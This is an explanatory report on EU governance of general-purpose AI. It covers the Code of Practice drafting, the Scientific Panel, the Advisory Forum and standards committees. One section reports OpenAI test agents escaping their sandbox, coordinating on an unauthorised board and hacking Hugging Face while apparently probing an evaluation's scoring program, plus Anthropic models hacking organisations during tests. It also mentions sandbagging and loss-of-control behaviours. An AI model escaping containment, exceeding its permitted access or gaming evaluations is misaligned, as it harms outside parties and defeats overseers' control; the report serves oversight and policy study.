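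The experts had little time for a document of this importance. They published the first draft about six weeks after the opening meeting and described it as light in detail. After comments closed on 28 November, they had three weeks to read 354 submissions, hold further meetings and publish a second draft. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned readers not to treat unchanged passages as settled, because the experts might not have worked on them yet. The AI Office gave them organisational support and legal advice.

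The AI Office had also picked the drafters, and it would judge, together with the member states' AI Board, whether the finished Code was adequate. The drafters therefore had to write a Code that both bodies would accept, and they also needed one that companies would sign.

### How the risk assessment works

In the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company assesses and manages systemic risk. The company then fully assesses each model at least once before placing it on the EU market, and runs lighter tests throughout its development and use.

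A full assessment begins with identifying risks. A company must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, considering their nature and causes, and deciding which are systemic. For each of the four risks and any others it finds to be systemic, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

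The company then analyses each risk. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and tests the model itself. The tests must meet several conditions meant to prevent false reassurance. Testers must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as hard as a plausible attacker would, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. They should have access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards, if one exists. The chapter suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company uses the test results, the other information and the scenarios to estimate how probable and severe the harm would be.

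The company compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and for each of the four specified risks there must be at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Suppose a company sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first can find known flaws in software, one in the second can break into a small firm's network without help, and one in the third can do the same to a well-defended bank. Testers place a new model in the first tier, but it completes most of the steps of a second-tier attack. Before releasing it as a first-tier model, the company has to apply a safety margin that allows for incomplete testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users get round.

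If the company finds the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. The protections can be safety measures, such as filtering the model's answers or giving access only to vetted users, or security measures against theft. At a minimum, security has to withstand insiders and capable criminals. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

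Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report before the model goes on the market. In it, the company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions it would no longer be. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did without having to rely on the company's summary of the scores.

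This procedure is much more definite than anything in Article 55, but it leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the drafters asked participants whether a common standard for severity tiers was emerging, and in the second draft they wanted tiers to be comparable between companies where possible. The final version asks each signatory to define and justify its own tiers. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models with equal care, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the Code. To object, the AI Office would have to show that one of the justifications was inadequate, without an agreed figure to measure it against.

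Risk estimates vary in the same way. A company may express one as a probability distribution, a range of percentages and euros, or a single word such as "moderate". The drafters probably had little choice but to allow this, because researchers have no reliable way to quantify most of these risks. But this variety limits what officials can learn by comparing reports.

### Which risks every company has to assess

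The list of risks changed more visibly than most of the text. The list matters because a company can't dismiss a listed risk as irrelevant to its model.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation and loss of trust in the media | Listed, limited to large-scale harmful manipulation | Listed |
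| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Not listed |

Alongside the first draft, the chairs asked how to decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks to add first, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. In the second draft, they put such images in a new category of additional risks, which companies would have to consider but not automatically treat as systemic. They also published the criteria they had used for the main list.

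Three of the criteria were practical. Major international documents should recognise the risk, a model provider should be able to assess it, and earlier work should have shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed. These criteria favour risks for which safety researchers and large developers had already built tests, such as hacking and biological weapons. One of the international documents cited was the interim version of a scientific report on advanced AI that Bengio chaired. This was not improper, since he was appointed for his expertise, but it shows how research can enter a legal text when the researchers who produced it help choose the criteria.

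The AI Office also had a reservation about the list. In a note printed in the second draft, it observed that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code, so the list "might ultimately be better placed" in the Office's own guidelines. The drafters could therefore have lost control of the subject, but the list stayed in the Code.

The third draft removed discrimination from the main list of risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) objected that the selected risks included neither discrimination nor harm to privacy, although a recital of the Act names both. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also criticised the narrower range of risks and said the safeguards overall had become considerably weaker since the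 first draft. Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for open models, had opposed the selection from the start and did so again in its comments, *EU AI Act*. It wanted companies to be able to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the technology years ahead.

These critics got little of what they wanted. The final text includes non-discrimination and privacy among the examples that a company has to draw on when it looks for further risks. The company then decides whether those risks are systemic for its model. CDT's objection was on record almost four months before publication, early enough to influence the text, but the list of specified risks didn't change in the way CDT wanted.

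It is less clear who wanted discrimination removed from the list. The explanation printed with the second draft credits no group with any change to the list, and the final chapter has no explanatory notes. There is a plausible legal reason for the removal. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas the second draft attributed discrimination to models' "propensities", meaning their tendencies, and much weaker models also discriminate. A careful lawyer could have concluded without any lobbying that discrimination did not belong on the list, and a company that disliked the duty could have used the same argument. The change does not meet the test of influence because no group is credited with it.

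Loss of control, by contrast, survived every round, even though it is harder to test for than discrimination and some critics regard it as speculative. It is one of the main concerns of AI safety researchers, and their role is evident from the text itself, because people who had argued for years that the risk was serious signed it as drafters. But the Act's recitals already mention models that escape human control, so other drafters would have had to address the subject too. The safety researchers most likely affected its prominence and the detail of its definition, which covers deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed.

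### The duty to use outside evaluators

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so the first draft asked signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", conducted by the AI Office or suitable third parties. It didn't specify what testing was sufficient or which third parties were suitable. The chairs put both questions to the participants and also asked when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

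The chairs reported conflicting answers in the second draft. Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the duty could become a system of pre-release approval, and that it might be burdensome without being useful. Other groups insisted on mandatory testing before deployment. All of them wanted to know who would count as a qualified assessor.

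In the second draft, the chairs attached conditions to the requirement for outside assessors, a revision they described as a direct response to the feedback. A company needed outside assessors before release only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found no assessor, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. The chairs also pointed out that companies would remain free to disagree with an assessor's recommendations. They presented several of these points as answers to the providers' concerns.

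This is the clearest case of influence in the drafting of the Code. The request came before the change, the change went in the direction requested, and the drafters explained why they made it. Their account is credible because independent drafters have little to gain from admitting that they relaxed a duty after the companies it would bind complained. However, they credit providers as a group and name no company. The criteria for a qualified assessor meet the same three conditions, but all sides had asked for them, so their inclusion can't be attributed to any one group.

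The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft for making it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, reported that the draft narrowed third-party evaluations and allowed a grace period until November 2025. Both descriptions can be correct, because a duty can start later and apply in fewer cases but be harder for companies to avoid where it applies.

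The final chapter requires outside evaluation for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. Samwald and colleagues allow two exemptions. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

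For the second exemption, the reference must be a model that has completed the Code's full assessment, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out, provided there is no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The company must know the reference model well, a condition it automatically meets if it built the model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and no other feature or new scenario may materially raise the risk. A slightly cheaper version of last year's model might qualify. A new flagship that beats its predecessor on hacking tests would not qualify for the risk of cyberattacks, but it could still qualify for another risk where its scores hadn't risen.

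The scope of the duty has changed less since the second draft than the wording suggests. In both versions, a model can avoid outside testing if it adds nothing to existing risk or if no evaluator is available. The main difference is that a company could previously offer whatever evidence it considered sufficient, and now has to meet a defined comparison. This stricter requirement is at least part of what advocates of mandatory testing had been asking for, but it is unproven whether they caused the change, because the final text doesn't explain its changes.

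Researchers who want to study a model after its release also gained from the drafting. The second draft called for "non-restrictive" access to released models, and industry respondents objected that this went well beyond current practice. The final text drops that term but still requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

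The 2023 white paper had also called for outside scrutiny, and Anderljung's name is on both texts, which directly links an academic proposal to a document with regulatory effect through one person. But the idea had many supporters by 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the Code as a whole drew largely on companies' existing safety practices, and its risk tiers do resemble those in policies Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023.

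### The complaint about privileged access

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organisations that monitor lobbying, complained that model providers had been given privileged access to the drafting. It was public knowledge that the European Commission invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round, in addition to their part in the working groups. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before anyone else had a draft to comment on. Civil society groups had to share their meetings with hundreds of other participants.

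The Commission's justification was that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code. It also had minutes taken at the workshops and promised to share them with all participants. The chairs said they were trying to keep the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In March 2025, after the last drafting round had begun, they announced additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

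Talking to providers separately makes good practical sense. Only they know how their tests run, how long an evaluation takes and what would delay a release, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would be useless. These reasons justify consulting providers about feasibility, but they are weaker on questions such as whether discrimination belongs on the list of risks, where a company's technical knowledge gives it no special authority. The other participants can read in the minutes what was said, but usually too late to respond in the same round.

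The effect of providers' extra access is hard to measure. The drafters relaxed the duty concerning outside evaluators after holding workshops with providers, but they had also received 354 written submissions, and providers could have made the same points in writing. Providers later had to accept a stricter version of the duty. The workshops may have mattered most for objections that never reached a public draft.

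### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Companies, for their part, complained that parts of the Code created duties the legislators had never adopted. Meta made this complaint most prominently. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. He said the Code brought legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

The European Commission replies that the Code imposes no obligations and is guidance that helps companies meet their existing duties without extending them. In their statement on the safety chapter, the drafters similarly describe it as a voluntary tool that specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, which implies that there may be other ways. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the statement on its website.

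The duty to use outside evaluators is a good test of the two positions. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The chairs relied on their interpretation of recital 114, which refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, and this one treats internal and external testing as alternatives, while the final chapter normally asks for both. Meta therefore had a point about the wording. In the Commission's defence, Article 55 also requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, and one can reasonably argue that this now includes an outside check.

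The Code is voluntary, but signing it affects how the Act is enforced. A company that signs can expect the AI Office to concentrate on whether it follows the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, may receive more requests for information. Even full adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

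In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could mostly manage even the most demanding requirements, but added that this didn't mean the draft was free of problems. The third draft dropped the second's numerical performance indicators, such as a target of giving outside assessors access within 30 days of a request, and the drafters told participants not to expect them back. This gave companies more freedom in how they followed the Code but made it harder for officials to check compliance.

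### Who signed, and what has changed since August 2026

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta was the most prominent company to refuse. Nearly all the Western companies for which the safety chapter was mainly written therefore accepted it, including its unusual emphasis on loss of control. This supports the drafters' judgement of what was feasible, but it may also mean that the chapter added little to what those companies were already doing.

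Signing placed little burden on companies at first. The European Commission promised that, for a year from 2 August 2025, it would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they hadn't yet implemented all of them. The AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply fully. Since that grace period ended on 2 August 2026, it no longer protects a signatory that ignores part of the method. A signatory whose risk tiers are too lenient may have to defend them to officials who can now impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

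The public has little evidence of how closely companies follow the Code, because companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office. Officials are the first to see the random samples, the outside evaluators' results and the reasons for releasing a model, and a dispute about them can remain confidential. Only the AI Office can therefore compare how much risk different companies consider acceptable, a question the drafters left open.

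The thirteen experts no longer control the text. The AI Office is to review it at least every two years and can organise updates, though according to the third draft, a new version would apply only to signatories who sign it. European harmonised standards, which different specialists would write, may eventually replace the Code.

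## The EU's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to classify and test them. They can also formally warn the Office about a particular model by issuing a qualified alert, which the Office has to consider, but they can't write or amend rules. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, almost a year after it published the Code of Practice. On the same day, it appointed a much larger Advisory Forum, whose members represent companies, civil society and other interests.

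### How an expert gets onto the Panel

Applications for the Scientific Panel opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists these areas as model evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, misuse, offensive hacking, AI companies' own security, risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, and the measurement of training compute.

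Much of the wording in that list comes from AI safety research, so safety researchers would have had little trouble showing that their work was relevant. The list includes safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), models that copy themselves out of a company's servers, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Specialists in discrimination or fundamental rights could qualify too, but those subjects appear only as examples within broader areas.

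Under the call, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, when they apply or during their two-year term. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out the Panel's rules, is slightly looser, excluding only ties that "could affect" a member's independence. Both texts concern the expert's own job and contracts. If an AI company funds the expert's university or institute, the expert must disclose the funding in a declaration of interests.

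The declaration covers the previous five years of employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding, as well as current investments, patents and the interests of spouses, parents and children. If someone answers yes to a question, officials decide whether there is a conflict, and they can still appoint the person on condition that he or she stays out of certain discussions or votes. This is a sensible compromise, because many people who know how companies test advanced models learned it at those companies or with their funding. The European Commission publishes the declarations so that outsiders can check them, but it also takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

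Panel members sign a confidentiality declaration and follow the Commission's rules on classified information. The Commission pays them only when it has appointed them as rapporteur (the member who leads the task) or contributor for a task that the AI Office requested. Otherwise they can claim travel costs and sometimes living expenses. For most members, the Panel is therefore an occasional duty alongside another job, usually at a university.

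The 60 appointments took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Several of the new members had already influenced the EU's rules or tried to. Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung were among the nine drafters of the Code's safety chapter. Lorenzo Pacchiardi led the study for the Joint Research Centre on modified models, and Miles Brundage had published criticism of the Code's second draft. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on the risks of advanced AI, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian specialist in AI policy, as vice-chair.

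This continuity is useful because these people know the rules and the reasons behind them. It also means some members may have to judge whether methods they helped write are working. The independence rules don't directly cover that kind of interest, because they mainly concern ties to companies and other outside bodies.

### The dispute over national quotas

Nationality also affects who can join. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) is supposed to have between one and three members. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the Panel's 60 seats, or 48, which leaves at most 12 for people from other countries.

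Kai Zenner, who worked on the AI Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, objected to national quotas. The argument against them is that a technical body needs the best specialists, who are unevenly spread across countries. Few people have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them work in Britain or the United States. A quota can force the Commission to reject a fourth strong candidate from Germany and take a weaker one from a country with no member yet.

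One argument for quotas is that governments may accept the Panel's advice more readily if one of their own nationals sits on it. This matters because the Panel also serves national authorities, which can ask for its help in policing AI products. Another is that without a limit, a few large countries could take most of the seats. As a safeguard, the Commission can leave a country without a member if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if filling the seat would leave a gap in the Panel's expertise.

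According to the European Commission's list of members, all 27 EU countries have at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three, and the limit may well have excluded good candidates there. Eleven members, one fewer than the rules allow, come from outside these 30 countries, including two each from Britain, Canada and the United States. The limit on outsiders therefore probably did little damage.

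Outsiders can't easily tell whether the quotas lowered the Panel's overall quality. To do so, they would need to compare the members with the qualified candidates on the Commission's reserve list, which it doesn't have to publish. The quotas apply to nationality, not place of work, so a Lithuanian employed in California fills a Lithuanian seat. This makes it easier to find a strong candidate from a small country, but it weakens the argument that each member brings knowledge of a national system.

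### How a qualified alert works

Suppose a member of the Panel finds that a small distilled model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, can break into company networks as well as the leading models can. The model is below the EU's compute threshold, so its provider has none of the extra duties for systemic risk. The member thinks the AI Office should step in.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. Both might apply here. Reasonable suspicion is enough, so the member doesn't have to prove that the model has caused or will cause harm.

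Members can start preparing an alert without permission from the AI Office, but they would do this work unpaid because the Commission pays only for tasks that the Office has requested. A few members with access to enough computers could test an openly released model themselves, but they may need documents from the company if only the developer can examine the model fully.

The Panel can't demand these documents itself. A rapporteur backed by a third of the members has to ask the AI Office for them and explain why the task would be impossible without the documents. Officials appoint the rapporteur in consultation with the chair, so a member with a concern can't simply take on the role. The Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request to the company. Members can also gather evidence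 from outside groups at a hearing.

| Action | Support needed among 60 members | Who decides what happens next | Time limit for that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing with outside groups | 3 | The chair, who may ask the Secretariat to organise it | None |
| Request for a company's documents | 20 | The AI Office, then the Commission | Two weeks |
| Qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office | Two weeks |

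If the company provides the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task (normally two) may see them under the confidentiality rules, and only for a limited time. A majority for the alert requires 31 votes, so at least 28 would normally have to come from members who rely on what those three colleagues tell them about the evidence. A cautious member could reasonably decline to support a public accusation without seeing the evidence, even if it is strong.

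An alert must contain the facts, the Panel's reasons and contact details for the provider. The Panel sends it through a secure online system and can correct or withdraw it later. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, starting when it considers the alert complete, so a request for more information can delay the deadline.

The Office then either closes the alert or takes action, and it must inform the AI Board of member states before acting. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers designed to escalate. The Office can require documents and information, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can also evaluate the model, and may appoint members of the Panel to do so. Finally, it can ask the provider to take specific measures, which under the Act may include withdrawing the model from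 the market. In the example, the Commission could also designate the small model as carrying systemic risk, and its provider would then have to assess and reduce that risk just as the largest developers must.

The Office must look at a model after an alert, but nothing requires it to act. Under the European Commission's rules, the Office must give reasons for refusing the Panel a company's documents, but not for closing an alert. If the Office acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the Panel advise on the measures.

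The Panel also depends on the AI Office for its daily work. The Office and the Joint Research Centre provide its Secretariat, which proposes the Panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them before members can adopt them. This gives the part-time experts the staff support they need. It also gives the Office, which receives the Panel's alerts, a say in the detailed procedure for issuing them.

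### Ten months without a Panel

The Commission had counted on qualified alerts to help it oversee general-purpose models in the first year of the rules. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later. Until then, the AI Office could talk to companies informally but could not compel them to answer. Alerts from independent experts could have identified dangerous models during that year and given officials a reason to raise them with the developers.

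No Panel existed to issue them for ten of those twelve months. The Commission adopted the rules for the Panel in March 2025 and opened applications three months later, seven weeks before the first duties applied. After applications closed, the Commission took eight and a half months to choose the members. The quotas, the checks for conflicts of interest and the search for people in eight specialities may explain part of the delay. The Panel was formed two months before the Commission could use its full powers, and the most serious incident so far happened during those two months.

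### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for open models. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that they weren't supposed to be able to leave.

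The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was responsible. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a separate investigation the same month, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

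Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). Commission officials were already in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express. The AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers and adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

These incidents also exposed a legal problem. The AI Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this puts the incidents outside the Office's authority. However, a Commission official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. According to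 Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The dispute matters for the Panel because a company's most capable model is often unreleased. If the lawyers are right, the Office might be able to do little about an alert on such a model, however good the evidence. The Commission's reading would let the Office intervene, but only after the model had got out. Neither reading gives the Panel a clear way to stop an unsafe test before it starts.

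### What the Panel has done so far

On 26 August, three and a half weeks after the Commission's powers began, the news service MLex reported the first official requests for information under the Act. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, later told journalists that about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, and that about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* also quotes her saying that the Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should be done. It is unclear whether Panel members helped write that guidance.

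The Panel held its first regular meeting online. On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement and monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

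On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her admitting that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

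The Panel's first documented effect on enforcement came after the special meeting. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's report on the Panel's November meeting, credits the Panel with supplying questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and security.

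The evidence for that effect is good but incomplete. The Commission had little reason to credit the Panel unless the contribution was real, although it benefits from appearing to listen to independent scientists. The Panel's suggestions are not public, so nobody outside can tell which final questions came from its members and which the Office would have asked anyway. The number of breakouts and their effect in Europe are fairly obvious things for any regulator to ask about. The question about changes to risk assessment seems more likely to have come from specialists, though this is only a guess.

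Punto Informatico gives the Panel more credit, reporting that the Office followed its advice when it asked companies about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Those subjects match the earlier round of requests, which companies had received by late August, so the October meeting can't have prompted that round. Panel members might have given advice earlier, but the Commission credits them only with questions added after 9 October.

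News reports also differ on how far the case has gone. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies in October. But in Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, which suggests it had not yet done so. If the Commission finds that a company's safeguards were inadequate, it can fine the company, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the same maximum fines as for other breaches by providers of general-purpose models.

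The Panel first met in person on 23 November. Its members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The last four closely follow the risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess. The word "socio-technical" may leave room for subjects such as discrimination, which the Code's drafters removed from their list. Compute thresholds are not among the five areas, although the call had asked for people who could measure compute and the Commission had not finished its review of the 10^25 threshold by the spring. Members could propose further topics, so the Panel may still take up thresholds.

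The European Commission's published accounts of the Panel's work up to 25 November 2026 do not mention any qualified alert. This is weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because alerts go through a confidential channel, and the Panel's rules require publication of its opinions and recommendations but do not specifically mention alerts. But the Commission has publicised much smaller contributions, and in its known work on the July incidents, the Panel helped with questions the Office was already asking. An alert would have added little in that case, since officials knew about the models and had begun to act. It would be more useful for a model that the Office had overlooked.

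### The Advisory Forum and the Lead Scientific Adviser

The Advisory Forum has 174 members, almost three times as many as the Panel. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the European standards bodies. Panel members must be independent of AI providers and serve in a personal capacity, whereas a company's representative on the Forum is there to explain what the company needs. The Forum covers the whole Act, including AI in schools or hospitals, but it cannot issue qualified alerts.

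The Advisory Forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs and adopted rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at the Portuguese data company Starkdata, represents the commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who represents the other members, works for the European branch of CDT, the digital rights group that had objected when the Code's drafters stopped requiring companies to assess discrimination. As co-chair, she has regular access to officials, though the Forum can only advise them.

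The AI Office suggested the subjects it wanted the Forum's views on, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups. A body the size of the Forum can show officials how a rule would affect many kinds of organisation. It is less suited to settling a technical question, such as how hard testers should try to draw out a model's hidden abilities, because most members would have no experience in the area and some would have a commercial stake in the answer.

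The two bodies exchange information. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës presented the Panel's work to the Forum at its November meeting. Two days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lázaro Cabrera spoke to the member states' representatives (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). National governments can therefore hear the experts' views without relying on the AI Office to pass them on.

The AI Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, whose job is to safeguard the scientific quality of its work, especially its evaluations of models. The adviser is a Commission employee who works inside the Office and so can comment on drafts before anyone else sees them and follow cases from day to day. A Panel member, by contrast, needs the support of 19 colleagues to ask for a company's documents. But the adviser answers to the Office's management and can't issue a qualified alert, and the public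 may never learn of a disagreement between the adviser and the Office's leadership about a model.

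## European standards committees, with a comparison to China

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to explain how to comply with an EU law. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards for the AI Act come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.

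The European standards committee JTC 21 mainly writes standards for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software. A frontier model is not a high-risk system in itself, although a company that builds a recruitment tool on one may need these standards. JTC 21 still matters to AI safety researchers because it is writing the EU's general method for managing AI risk, and a later standard for frontier models could well start from that text.

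### From request to legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Commission asked them for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced that request with an amended one in 2025.

Experts in five working groups write the drafts and settle disagreements by consensus. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that at this stage they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. A draft often begins with an open call for contributions, which favours anyone who already has a company policy to submit. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that they explain the law and comment on drafts,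 but have no vote and don't write the text.

Countries take part through mirror committees, in which each national body brings together companies, researchers and other interested people to agree on a national position. Its delegation must then present that position in JTC 21, where only national delegations vote.

| Stage | Who decides | Progress of the risk management standard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | Made in May 2023, amended in 2025 |
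| Drafting | Experts in the working group, by consensus | Began in April 2024 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country can comment; national bodies vote | Draft dated May 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | The committee may skip it if the enquiry vote is positive |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | Not yet reached |

A finished standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Officials first check it against a list of criteria, for example, that its requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people should be able to repeat its tests. Parliament or a member state can object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

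The quality management standard was the first to get through the committee under the Commission's request. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025, and the enquiry closed in January 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the standard as published by July under the number EN 18286:2026.

### How a researcher joins, and what it costs

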